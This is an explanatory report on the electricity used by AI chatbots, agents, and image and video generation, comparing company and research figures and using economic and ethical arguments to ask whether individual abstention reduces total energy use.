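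The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, working with France's environmental agency and a consulting firm. A 400-token answer caused emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 38 times Google's figure for a median prompt. The two companies counted different things, and emissions can't be converted into electricity use without knowing how the power was generated, so the gap is weak evidence of how much energy each service uses.

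Newer company figures are scarce. The IEA's 2026 review of disclosures still relied on Google's and OpenAI's numbers from 2025, which the agency thought were probably already too high. For text, the savings from newer chips alone support that view. In tests with the same limit on waiting time, Chung and colleagues found that B200 chips used a median of 35% less energy than H100s. Longer answers and agents increase energy use, and no company figure in the IEA's review shows the net effect.

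### Objections to the company figures

Google's median doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues argue that a small number of long prompts and lightly used models distort the mean, by amounts that vary a lot over time. That is a good reason to use the median to describe an ordinary prompt, but not to estimate how much energy many people would save in total. If the ratio of Gemini's mean to its median were the same as in Garland and Heneghan's simulation, the mean would be about 0.65 Wh, but nobody outside Google knows whether that ratio applies.

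The figure also covers only text. The IEA points out that text queries, even on a huge scale, would account for a small part of the computing capacity AI companies plan to build. The rest must be for training, images and video, agents or business services, but none of the companies that publish per-query figures has said how it will divide its capacity among them. A text figure is still the right one for someone deciding whether to type a question.

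The figure excludes training, so it is a poor measure of AI's whole footprint, but this doesn't change how much energy a user directly saves by skipping a prompt.

The carbon figure is more open to challenge. Google reports 0.03 grams per median prompt using market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean power it buys. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are. Google's 2024 average was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour under the market-based method and 345 under the location-based one. Using the higher number, with the same allowance for manufacturing the hardware, a median prompt causes about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much. Google's method follows a recognised standard, and its purchases may help to fund clean generation. The choice of method does not affect the energy figure of 0.24 Wh.

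Prompts also vary in size. Google and OpenAI don't say how many tokens their typical prompts and answers contain, so a fall in energy per prompt could come from shorter answers as well as better technology. *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (May 2026) proposes that researchers report joules per token, along with PUE, how fully the machines are used, and a fixed standard of quality and speed. The fixed standard is essential because a small model can produce tokens that use little energy but are less useful. Even then, one model's energy per token varies with the task, as the Qwen 3 results show. Publishing both energy per prompt and the usual number of tokens would solve most of this problem.

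Chung and colleagues also point out that Google's results come from internal systems and may not apply elsewhere. Other companies' services may well be less efficient. But only a service's operator can measure its idle machines and real batch sizes, so better evidence would have to come from more disclosures like Google's.

### How much the task matters

The IEA's 2026 report compares the energy of different text tasks:

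| Task | Chip energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Simple text answer, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 |
| Simple text answer, larger model (Qwen3-235B) | 0.31 |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Answer with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agent with reasoning | about 50 |

These figures include only the energy used by the chips, and they don't represent an optimised commercial service. The three for single answers come from the AI Energy Score, so the model handled one query at a time. The IEA calculated the two for agents by assuming four to six consecutive calls to a model and scaling up the energy by the number of tokens. It presents them as a guide to the order of magnitude.

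The lowest figure, 0.05 Wh, looks odd beside the 1.72 Wh that the same benchmark gave for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size that also ran unbatched. Much shorter answers could explain the difference, but the IEA doesn't give their length. That figure is therefore a weak basis for estimating how much energy a real chat uses.

The table shows a 150-fold increase when the same 70-billion-parameter model reasons before answering. Other measurements show smaller increases. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Energy Score's researchers found reasoning used 30 times more energy on average across 40 open models, and far more for some. In ML.ENERGY's batched tests, chat answers averaged 184 joules (0.05 Wh) and reasoning answers 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference came from reasoning answers using about ten times as many tokens, and the rest came from higher energy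 per token. Large models use far more than the average. According to Oviedo and colleagues, ML.ENERGY measured a median of 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens.

Turning reasoning off may not give a user the full 25-fold saving. Chung and colleagues gave the reasoning models graduate-level science problems and the other models ordinary conversation, so the reasoning models also had harder questions. An easy question may need only a little reasoning, so turning it off would save less.

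### Images and video

The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists 0.19 to 1.64 Wh of chip energy per generated image across 12 open models, tested in February 2025 without batching. Most images in that test used more energy than Google's median text prompt, even without counting the rest of the server, but the most energy-intensive image used less than one long reasoning answer from DeepSeek-R1.

Video generation uses far more energy, with Chung and colleagues measuring between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules of chip energy per clip, or about 7 to 320 Wh. The highest figure came from HunyuanVideo, which generated 129 frames at 720p, about five seconds of video at 24 frames a second. That clip used as much energy as about 1,300 median Gemini text prompts, although the video figure covers only the chips and the Gemini figure covers the whole service. The study tested open models in a laboratory,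 and commercial video services may use more or less.

Image and video models refine random noise in repeated steps, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28. Resolution and the number of frames can also matter more than model size. CogVideoX 1.5, a video model with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 because it generated video at a higher resolution.

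Prompts that include images or video also use more energy, even when the answer is text. Adding an image multiplied energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. With a small model, the ordinary processors took so long to prepare the files that the AI chip was underused much of the time.

Users of the open image and video models can often choose the number of steps, the resolution and the length of a clip. Someone who makes videos could save more energy by generating one fewer clip, or a smaller one, than by skipping hundreds of typed questions.

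## What all personal AI use adds up to

An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh of electricity a day. Ostrovsky's figure for a free chatbot's reply is 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy spent developing the model. At that rate, a household would have to send about 480 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Masley assumes 0.3 Wh per prompt and puts the number at about 1,000.

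Hardly anyone writes that much. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and about a billion people used it each week by June 2026. That works out to two or three prompts per user per day, or somewhat more because ChatGPT had fewer users in 2025. Five messages a day use 3 Wh, about 0.01% of the household's electricity.

### People who use agents all day

Someone who hands work to agents can use much more electricity. The IEA estimates that an agent's task with reasoning uses about 50 Wh, so 20 tasks a day use 1 kWh, or 3.4% of the household's electricity. That estimate covers only the chips, and in *How much electricity does AI consume?* Hannah Ritchie doubles it to 100 Wh to include the rest of the data centre. Her example of a heavy user, who runs four tasks an hour for six hours, uses 2.4 kWh a day, about as much as one tumble dryer cycle.

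Estimates based on logs of real use are similar. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code log every call to the model, and the tokens it processed, on the user's computer, so a user can count tokens exactly and has to estimate only the energy per token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, started from Epoch AI's estimate that a question about a 100,000-token text uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, and a tenth of the reading price for text it has already processed and stored. Couch assumed that energy follows the same ratios, which gives about 390 Wh per million tokens read, 1,950 per million written and 39 per million reread from storage.

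Couch's median session had 24 calls to the model, only five of them prompted by a message he typed. It processed 592,000 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh. His median working day, with two or three agents running at once for several hours, used 1,300 Wh, which he compares to an extra dishwasher run. The weak point of the estimate is the link between price and energy, and Couch concedes that price ratios reflect business strategy.

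Zeke Hausfather's AI use averaged 3.0 kWh a day over the eight weeks of logs that Skeptical Science published, with estimates ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh depending on the method. He used the most, 11 kWh, on a day when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical dataset. His median session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's and processed about 17 times as many tokens, so the two estimates differ mainly because the two men used agents differently.

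| One day's use | Wh | Share of a US household's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 free chatbot messages | 3 | 0.01% |
| 100 chatbot questions at 0.3 Wh | 30 | 0.1% |
| 10 "deep research" reports, Masley's guess | 300 | 1% |
| 20 agent tasks, chips only | 1,000 | 3.4% |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 | 4.5% |
| Ritchie's imagined heavy user | 2,400 | 8% |
| Average day in the Skeptical Science logs | 3,000 | 10% |

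Much of the use at the bottom of the table is for work. Couch writes software and Hausfather works for a technology company, so an employer may have as much say over this electricity use as they do. Both are also far from typical users.

For such users, the choice of model matters more than the number of questions. Hausfather estimates, again from prices, that small models use a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token as the largest ones, and he increasingly sends searches and mechanical work to them. If he moved the work behind half of his average daily energy use to a model that needs a sixth as much, he would save about 1.25 kWh a day, the energy used by 2,000 free chatbot messages.

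### Everyone's questions together

The IEA's report estimates how much electricity all the world's chatbot questions might use. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches and four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and allows 1 Wh for each to include some heavier requests. That comes to 10 GWh a day, or about 3.65 TWh a year, which would be about 0.75% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. Ritchie puts AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh, and the questions would be 2.4% of that.

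An allowance of 1 Wh per query is generous for ordinary chat but too low for a mixture with many long answers. Oviedo and colleagues simulated the energy use of a billion queries a day, including that of spare machines. When all the queries were ordinary, they used 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a billion watt-hours) a day. When a tenth of the queries were long, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the total rose to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries used about 60% of it.

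| Assumption | GWh a day per billion queries | TWh a year for 10 billion a day | Share of AI-focused data centres, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 1 Wh per query | 1.0 | 3.65 | 2.4% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries | 0.73 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| The same, a tenth of them long | 1.7 | 6.2 | 4.0% |
| Ordinary queries after efficiency gains | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| A tenth long, after efficiency gains | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.9% |

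The 1.2 TWh in the fourth row is the Microsoft team's headline total for 10 billion queries a day. It assumes that better models, software and chips have already made each query 1.5 to 3 times more efficient. Some of those gains have probably arrived since, but the 0.31 Wh median comes from the team's baseline scenario, which doesn't include them. The baseline total is more than twice as high.

The number of queries is the less certain input. If ChatGPT's prompts had tripled in a year, as the major providers' active users did, they would have reached 7.5 billion a day, and other chatbots would bring the world total to nearly 10 billion or more. Even 30 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each would use 11 TWh a year, about 7% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

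As a check, electricity use can also be estimated from company accounts, without counting queries. *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, starts with the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on running its services in 2025. It assumes that a quarter of this paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which gives 20 TWh. That is over 20 times the 0.9 TWh a year that ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would use at 1 Wh each.

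Electricity probably makes up less than the assumed quarter of the cost. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, according to the IEA, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. A kilowatt of capacity running nonstop uses only $876 of electricity a year at the same electricity price. Electricity would then be nearer a tenth of the cost, and OpenAI's services would have used roughly 6 to 8 TWh, or less if the machines were often idle.

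Even the lower figure is several times what the prompts would account for. OpenAI also sells its models to businesses and software developers and generates images and video, and those services may account for the difference. The published figures per query may also be too low. But if all 6 to 8 TWh had gone to chat, that would still have been only 4 to 5% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used that year.

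### What uses the rest

Ritchie calls this the "missing" energy puzzle. If all the world's text queries make up about 2% of AI-focused consumption, something else must use the other 98%. This gap is no reason to doubt the IEA's total, which is based on servers rather than queries and so includes all the electricity they use, even when idle.

Idle power may explain part of the gap. In the IEA's model, a server draws its idle power all the time, plus an amount that rises with use. At half load, the server in the Microsoft paper's supplement would draw 7 kilowatts, including 2.7 that it would draw even with no queries. Estimates that assume a fully loaded server leave out much of this idle power. However, Google included idle machines in its estimate, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the total energy per prompt.

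Final training runs are too small to account for the gap. Grok 4's reportedly used 0.31 TWh, and Ritchie notes that the largest reported runs stay below 1 TWh. Experiments add much more. Ostrovsky shows that the final run took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same held for Grok 4, developing it took more than 1.2 TWh, and ten efforts of that size a year would use over 12 TWh, about 8% of AI-focused consumption.

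Training uses less energy overall than inference, but Oviedo and colleagues name training among the main sources of strain on power grids, along with the speed of adoption and the concentration of new construction. A training run draws a lot of power in one place, while inference can be spread over many sites.

**AI built into other services.** Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, such as the summaries above search results, the ranking of social media posts, advertising, content moderation and translation. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, similarly suggests that individuals' use of language models is perhaps as little as 3% of all AI use. Gilbert wrote before coding agents spread widely, and the 3% is a share of use, not of energy.

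Search summaries can't account for most of this energy use. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI text query replaced every conventional web search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year in total. Most would have to come from ranking, advertising and similar systems, which run on a huge scale but whose energy use outsiders can't see. Users can avoid chatbots, but they can't turn off the systems that choose which advertisements they see. Belshaw, in *Oh I’m using more energy. I should really try to reduce it*, complains that companies put AI into so many products that people are almost forced to use it.

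glia.ca (2026) puts an hour of generated video at about 680 kWh, or almost 1 kWh for every five seconds. That is roughly three times the highest laboratory measurement per clip, which counted only the chips' energy use. At this rate, 145 million five-second clips a day would use 50 TWh a year, about a third of AI-focused consumption. No company publishes how many clips it generates.

**Agents at work.** A million people who used agents as heavily as Hausfather would use about 1.1 TWh a year, more than all of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 would use at 1 Wh per prompt. Forty-five million of them would use 50 TWh. Surely far fewer people used agents that heavily in 2025, but their number is growing quickly, and use is especially heavy inside AI companies.

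Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. Couch's logs work out to about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, $600 of computing uses about 45 kWh, which is as much electricity as Hausfather's agents used in 15 days and about 1.5 times what an American household uses in a day. This estimate is rough because the conversion rate comes from another company's models and from prices at the start of the year. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

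Even so, a thousand such researchers working 250 days a year would use only about 0.011 TWh. The agents run by AI companies' own staff therefore can't account for much of the total, though the experiments those agents launch may use far more. Adoption in other workplaces matters more. If ten million employees elsewhere each used a tenth as much electricity as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, they would use about 11 TWh a year, or 7% of AI-focused consumption in 2025.

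Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* gives a reason to be cautious about such projections. It cites a study in which agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy per query as a single model call, but adds that most agents now deployed are simple automations.

None of these parts can be estimated more precisely, because no company has published how its electricity use divides among training, experiments, chat, business customers, video and built-in features. According to the IEA, none of the companies that disclosed energy per query has said how it expects that figure to change as agents become common. Willison (2026) still considered Mistral's July 2025 report the best data available, but it did not separate training from inference. Anthropic, whose agent both Couch and Hausfather used, has not published its energy use per prompt or per token.

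### The argument over the arithmetic

Masley argues that adding up everyone's chatbot use doesn't make it a bigger concern, because emissions from everything else add up too. If chatbots cause a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they cause about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's. The logic is sound, and the IEA's numbers support it for electricity, since 3.65 TWh is about 0.01% of what the world uses.

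He also argues that time spent with a chatbot displaces activities that use more energy, such as driving or playing a video game. He adds that reading time limits the use of "deep research" requests, in which a chatbot searches and writes for several minutes. He guesses that each request uses 30 Wh, and since the reports take about half an hour to read, a person could get through only about 14 in a working day.

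A person's reading speed doesn't limit how much text agents process, because nobody reads most of it. In Hausfather's logs, the text the model wrote made up 0.4% of the tokens, and 96% came from the agent reprocessing its own earlier work.

In her 2025 article, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Ritchie made an exception for extreme power users and said AI's total demand was a problem. In a newer article that draws on the IEA's figures for agents, she calls a heavy agent user's footprint "not nothing". Couch agrees with both writers about chat but says his own use is large enough to make him think twice. He hasn't cut back, and instead gives money to groups working on clean energy.

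Critics object that this kind of accounting measures the wrong thing. A commenter on Ritchie's 2025 article compared chatbots with fast fashion, where each purchase is minor but everyone buys, which encourages companies to make more. glia.ca compares AI use with cars, which it says looked "trivial per-use, consequential in aggregate" in 1926.

The comparison with cars doesn't fit chat in 2025, because ordinary driving adds up to a large source of emissions, while ordinary chatting adds up to a few per cent of AI's electricity. The comparison is much stronger as a warning about what people might do next. A typical user who moved from five messages a day to 20 agent tasks would use over 300 times as much energy, and the chat figures would no longer be useful for estimating that person's energy use.

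Belshaw objects to focusing on personal footprints. He sees the problem as systemic, thinks governments should regulate large technology companies, and doubts that blaming users is a good strategy. Some of his figures are weak. For example, he says that making an AI image takes about as much energy as charging a phone. The image that used the most energy in the AI Energy Score test took 1.64 Wh of chip energy, while a phone charge takes roughly 12 Wh. His main point doesn't depend on that figure, and it is close to the view of Masley, who also wants climate campaigners to look for systematic change before lifestyle change. Gilbert also sees little sense in discouraging people from using ChatGPT, and suggests that governments may have to make AI companies report their electricity use.

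Masley and Ritchie are right on the narrow question. If everyone stopped asking chatbots questions and nobody took up the freed capacity, the saving would probably be 2 to 4% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. On the IEA's assumptions, it would be 3.65 TWh. Electricity use by all data centres grew by 69 TWh that year, so 19 days of growth would have cancelled the saving. A campaign that persuaded one user in a hundred to stop would save about 0.04 TWh.

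Agents and video are a much greater concern than chat, because a small number of people using them can consume more energy than a very large number of people who only chat. Hausfather doubts that restraint by heavy users like himself will "bend any curves". For 2025 he is probably right, since a million such users would account for about 0.7% of AI-focused consumption. That could change within a year or two if his habits became common among office workers.

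The fast-fashion objection also still holds despite the arithmetic, because it is about investment. The IEA expects the largest data centre companies to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, and says that the pace of building depends partly on what investors expect to earn. Investors consider ChatGPT's billion weekly users, among other things, even though most of those users pay nothing.

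John Q thinks investors have badly overestimated future demand. He calculates that the valuations of the leading AI companies imply growth in electricity use equal to half of current American demand, which he considers impossible. Ostrovsky reports that revenue at the fastest-growing company grew roughly tenfold a year between 2023 and June 2026, which gives the optimists some support. Either way, if user numbers help persuade investors to fund new data centres, a person who quits could reduce electricity use by more than the energy of the queries avoided. Multiplying the number of queries by the energy each one uses can't measure this additional effect.

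## What economic theory says happens when a user abstains

When someone gives up AI, AI's total energy use may fall by more or less than the energy their queries would have used, depending on how everyone else responds. Those responses take time, so the saving after a second differs from the saving after six months or five years.

### One missing query, from seconds to years

When a user skips a query, the server that would have answered it keeps running and processes a slightly smaller batch. Because a server draws power even when idle, skipping the query saves less than the average energy per query. At busy times it may save nothing, because another query takes its place in the batch.

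In the months after a user cuts back, the provider has a fixed number of chips that it has already bought or rented. If it is short of chips, it will put the freed capacity to other uses. Without changing its prices, it can loosen usage limits, answer faster, let models reason for longer or run more training. Once the provider has paid for the chips, any job worth more than the electricity it uses is worth running. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, so the provider has little reason to leave chips idle while it has such jobs. A provider with more chips than work would leave some idle, and the small energy saving would remain.

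Over several years, lower revenue and weaker forecasts may lead companies to order fewer servers. Not building a server saves all the energy it would have used, including idle power and cooling, so each avoided query then saves more energy than it does immediately. By then, though, other people may have increased their own use, offsetting part of the reduction.

### The pass-through formula

Economists can use two numbers to calculate how much one person's cutback reduces total use. The price elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which producers cut supply when the price falls by 1%.

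Suppose abstainers remove *a* per cent of all AI use and the price falls by *p* per cent as a result. Producers cut supply by *s* × *p* per cent. Other users add *d* × *p* per cent, so total use falls by *a* − *d* × *p*. Supply and use have to match again, which means that *s* × *p* = *a* − *d* × *p*, and therefore *p* = *a* ÷ (*s* + *d*). Total use falls by *s* × *p*, and dividing that by *a* gives:

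**pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Fall in price if 1% of use disappears | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.83 |

When the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, extra use by other people offsets half of what abstainers give up, so pass-through (the share of the cut that lowers total use) is 0.5. If a million people each skipped ten 1-Wh queries a day, this would save about 1.8 GWh a year. If pass-through were 0.17, the saving would be about 0.6 GWh.

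The best-known use of this calculation concerns meat. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* sets it up for food in general, and the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk estimated it for particular products. Tomasik's *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009) reproduces the estimates from a draft of their book. Giving up a pound lowers total consumption by 0.56 pounds for milk, 0.68 for beef and 0.76 for chicken, and giving up one egg lowers it by 0.91 eggs.

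Such estimates depend heavily on the period they cover. *How much does consumption affect production?*, a forum post about chicken, mentions two published estimates, 0.06 and 0.76, and argues that both are too low in the long run. It reasons that producers won't keep selling below cost, so some eventually leave and the price returns to roughly where it started. On this view, if half of all chicken eaters became vegetarians for good, the industry would end up about half its size. Supply elasticity would be very high and pass-through close to 1. A commenter objected that producers' costs differ because some have better sites or cheaper labour. When demand falls, the producers with the highest costs leave first, the price stays a little lower, and the remaining customers buy a little more.

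The same disagreement applies to AI. Good sites, cheap power and memory chips are limited, so costs should rise as the industry grows, which keeps pass-through below 1. Large scale and research spending push costs down. If that effect were stronger, costs would rise as the industry shrank, other users would also cut back, and pass-through would exceed 1. The shortages of 2026 make this unlikely for now.

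The formula also assumes that a price brings supply and use into balance. Many AI users pay a flat subscription or nothing, and providers ration their use with limits and waiting times instead. Looser limits act much like a lower price, so the direction of the result should hold, but the elasticities are harder to measure than in the market for eggs.

### Chips and memory

The supply of new AI servers looks close to fixed for the next year or so. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits additions to about 25 gigawatts of servers a year through 2027, and the IEA notes that its Base Case adds servers at roughly that rate. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

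Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks', which suggests that the supply limit is real. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production. War damage in Qatar in early 2026 also temporarily cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool their machines.

In such a market, when a company cancels an order for AI chips, the main effect is that another buyer gets chips sooner. The IEA's generous estimate of the electricity used to answer all the world's chatbot questions is 3.65 TWh a year, an average draw of about 0.4 gigawatts. At 25 gigawatts a year, the industry adds that much in about six days. Even if everyone stopped asking chatbots questions, memory makers would probably still sell what they produce.

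Pass-through to the number of chips is therefore probably close to zero through 2027. It may not be exactly zero, because memory makers can shift some wafers to phones and computers if AI companies offer less for memory. Existing chips could also run at lower load, which would save some electricity, but their owners have a strong incentive to keep them busy.

Abstaining now could have more effect after 2027. Memory makers are deciding today on factories that will open in 2028 or later, and they base those decisions on the demand they expect. Power equipment takes even longer, with waits of two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines.

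Whether data centre builders respond to users' demand depends partly on who funds them. The IEA expects data centres to need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can fund themselves. In 2026, the largest data centre companies will spend almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly have to borrow. Lenders and shareholders care about future revenue. The stock-market value of newer cloud companies more than doubled between March and October 2025, then fell almost to where it started by February 2026 as investors worried about returns.

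McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, explain why a few weak companies can make a whole market respond to a small fall in price. Most chicken farmers absorb the fall, but those already close to giving up lose a contract or sell their land, and the industry shrinks. In AI, the equivalent would be heavily indebted cloud companies and planned data centres that have not yet found funding.

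Some builders respond less to customer demand. Governments increasingly regard data centres as essential to security and economic strength. At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for them by late 2025, and the European Commission wants to triple the European Union's capacity within five to seven years. Companies racing to build better models may also keep building data centres when sales are weak. These motives lower the supply elasticity, but not to zero. China's government also supports AI infrastructure, but its officials have warned against overinvestment, and developers there have cancelled many projects.

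### Can one user tip a decision?

No company cancels a data centre because one person stopped using a chatbot, so abstaining seems pointless even when supply responds to demand. Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades, mostly by asking whether one person who stops buying chicken affects how many chickens are raised.

Shelly Kagan and Alastair Norcross, who both defend judging actions by their consequences, argue that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small effect. In Norcross's example, the poultry industry raises 250,000 fewer chickens a year, but only once 10,000 people become vegetarians. Each new vegetarian has a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so the expected reduction per person is 25 chickens a year, the same number an average person eats.

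The same calculation applies to servers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider orders one more server for every 75,000 regular users, and that the server and its cooling use 75,000 kWh a year. A user who leaves has a 1-in-75,000 chance of preventing an order, so the expected saving is 1 kWh a year. If companies build in larger units, a user who leaves is less likely to prevent an order but saves more energy if they do, so the expected saving stays the same.

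Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replies that people often know they are far from the point where one more purchase would change production. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and discards the rest. Richard would print 25,000 if he ever sold more than 18,000. Buying one T-shirt could in principle trigger 5,000 more, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is almost nothing. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack at every stage, such as unsold meat that goes into pet food, and that it absorbs one shopper's decision. He makes the same argument about household electricity, saying that turning off the lights changes the local voltage too little for any power producer to measure.

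His critics accept that the expected effect doesn't always equal the average, as the T-shirt case shows, but they doubt that real markets resemble that case. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) point out in *Counting Your Chickens* that large changes in buying do change production. They use Norwood and Lusk's figure, which implies that buying a million more chickens would lead to about 760,000 more being raised. If each of those purchases had a negligible expected effect, the effects could not add up to 760,000. A single purchase could have a negligible expected effect only if it were very different from the others, and a shopper usually has no reason to think it is.

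Isaacs and colleagues also argue that one purchase matters in expectation even in markets with large buffers, because a shopper doesn't know total chicken sales well enough to say how close the next trigger is. Suppose the shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of only 10 million, or about 0.1%. The expected effect of buying one chicken is then still at least 0.68 chickens.

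Waste doesn't change this. A shop that always orders a thousand chickens too many still orders one more when it expects to sell one more. If changes in sales often fail to reach the farm, the effect of a million purchases shrinks in the same proportion as the effect of one. This also seems to answer the example of the lights. If small changes in demand never affected the grid, a million of them together wouldn't either, and power stations would not burn less fuel at night.

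*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. But the argument from uncertainty is unusually strong for AI. Providers' user numbers tripled in a year, and new uses such as agents make demand even harder to predict. Nobody can forecast next year's total demand to within 1%, let alone 0.1%, so nobody can know that a decision to quit falls far from a trigger. AI companies also keep spare machines, as Richard keeps spare T-shirts, but they base the size of that reserve on the traffic they expect.

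One person's expected effect should therefore be close to the average effect per person in a large group, but the size of the group's effect is a separate question. Isaacs and colleagues limit their argument to ordinary markets. They exclude, for example, a government that buys up surplus food, which would keep production high whatever people ate. The memory shortage has a similar result, because the industry would sell the same number of AI chips with a million fewer users. While the shortage lasts, the best reason to expect little effect from one person cutting back is that a million people cutting back would also have little effect.

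### Users who pay nothing

The formula works through prices, but most people who chat with AI use free versions. When a free user leaves, the provider loses no revenue and no longer has to pay for that person's answers. In the short run it has slightly more money and spare capacity, and it could use both for training.

Free users can still influence investment indirectly. Some would later become paying customers, and providers that sell advertising earn money from their attention. A shrinking user count could also make it harder to raise money, but since late 2025 investors have worried about whether AI companies can earn enough from the users they have, so a company that served fewer people for free might look healthier to them. One free user could therefore raise or lower investment, but probably has much less effect than a paying customer.

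Cancelling a subscription sends a clearer signal than cutting back on queries, and it may reduce electricity use more. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. A kilowatt of capacity costs $9,000 to $11,000 a year, including electricity, so $240 pays for 22 to 27 watts running all year, or about 200 kWh. An ordinary chat user's queries use around 1 kWh a year. The 200 kWh is an upper limit, because subscriptions also pay for staff and other costs, and other users would take up part of the saving. Still, the comparison suggests that a light user's subscription money could affect electricity use far more than their queries do.

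The energy saved depends on what the person does with the money instead. McMullen and Halteman consider the same question for people who stop buying chicken, since almost any other purchase pays someone who eats meat. They estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to only 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. If someone spends their AI money on restaurant meals, a similarly small share probably returns to AI companies. If they move their subscription to another AI company, all of the money still goes to the AI industry.

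### The same elasticity and the rebound effect

Demand elasticity also determines how much of an efficiency gain turns into lower electricity use. If each use of AI takes half the energy and the price also halves, the number of uses rises by a factor of 2 to the power *d*, where *d* is the elasticity. Because each use takes half the energy, total energy changes by a factor of 2 to the power (*d* − 1).

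| Demand elasticity | Use after the price halves | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

If usage stayed the same, the efficiency gain would save 50% of the energy. At an elasticity of 0.5, it saves only 29%, because increased use cancels 41% of the expected saving. If the elasticity is above 1, total energy use rises, which is the Jevons paradox. The IEA uses the term more loosely, for the wider adoption that follows when efficiency lowers costs. Wider adoption happens at any elasticity above zero, so it doesn't always raise total energy use.

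When demand for AI is highly elastic, other users more readily take up what an abstainer gives up, and efficiency gains are more likely to raise total energy use. Theory can't establish how elastic demand is, so that has to be estimated from past technologies and AI price cuts.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, expect demand for AI computing to stay high. Demand for earlier digital services such as search and video eventually levelled off because people have only so many hours in a day. Reasoning models, however, can use extra computing to produce better answers, and they can generate and check their own training data. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that even software a thousand times more efficient would probably lead to deeper reasoning and more use, not lower energy use.

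This argument shows that people could use more computing, but not that they will pay for it. An elasticity above 1 means that total spending on AI rises every time the price falls, which can't continue forever unless incomes grow as fast.

Narayanan and Pace (2025) model this limit in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* In their model, buyers divide a fixed budget between work done by AI and work done by people. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch to AI when it gets cheaper. Total spending on AI rises as its price falls only if this elasticity is above 1, and Narayanan and Pace expect it to increase as AI gets better. They suggest that executives such as Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who promise that cheaper AI will lead to far more use, are indirectly describing AI that replaces human labour.

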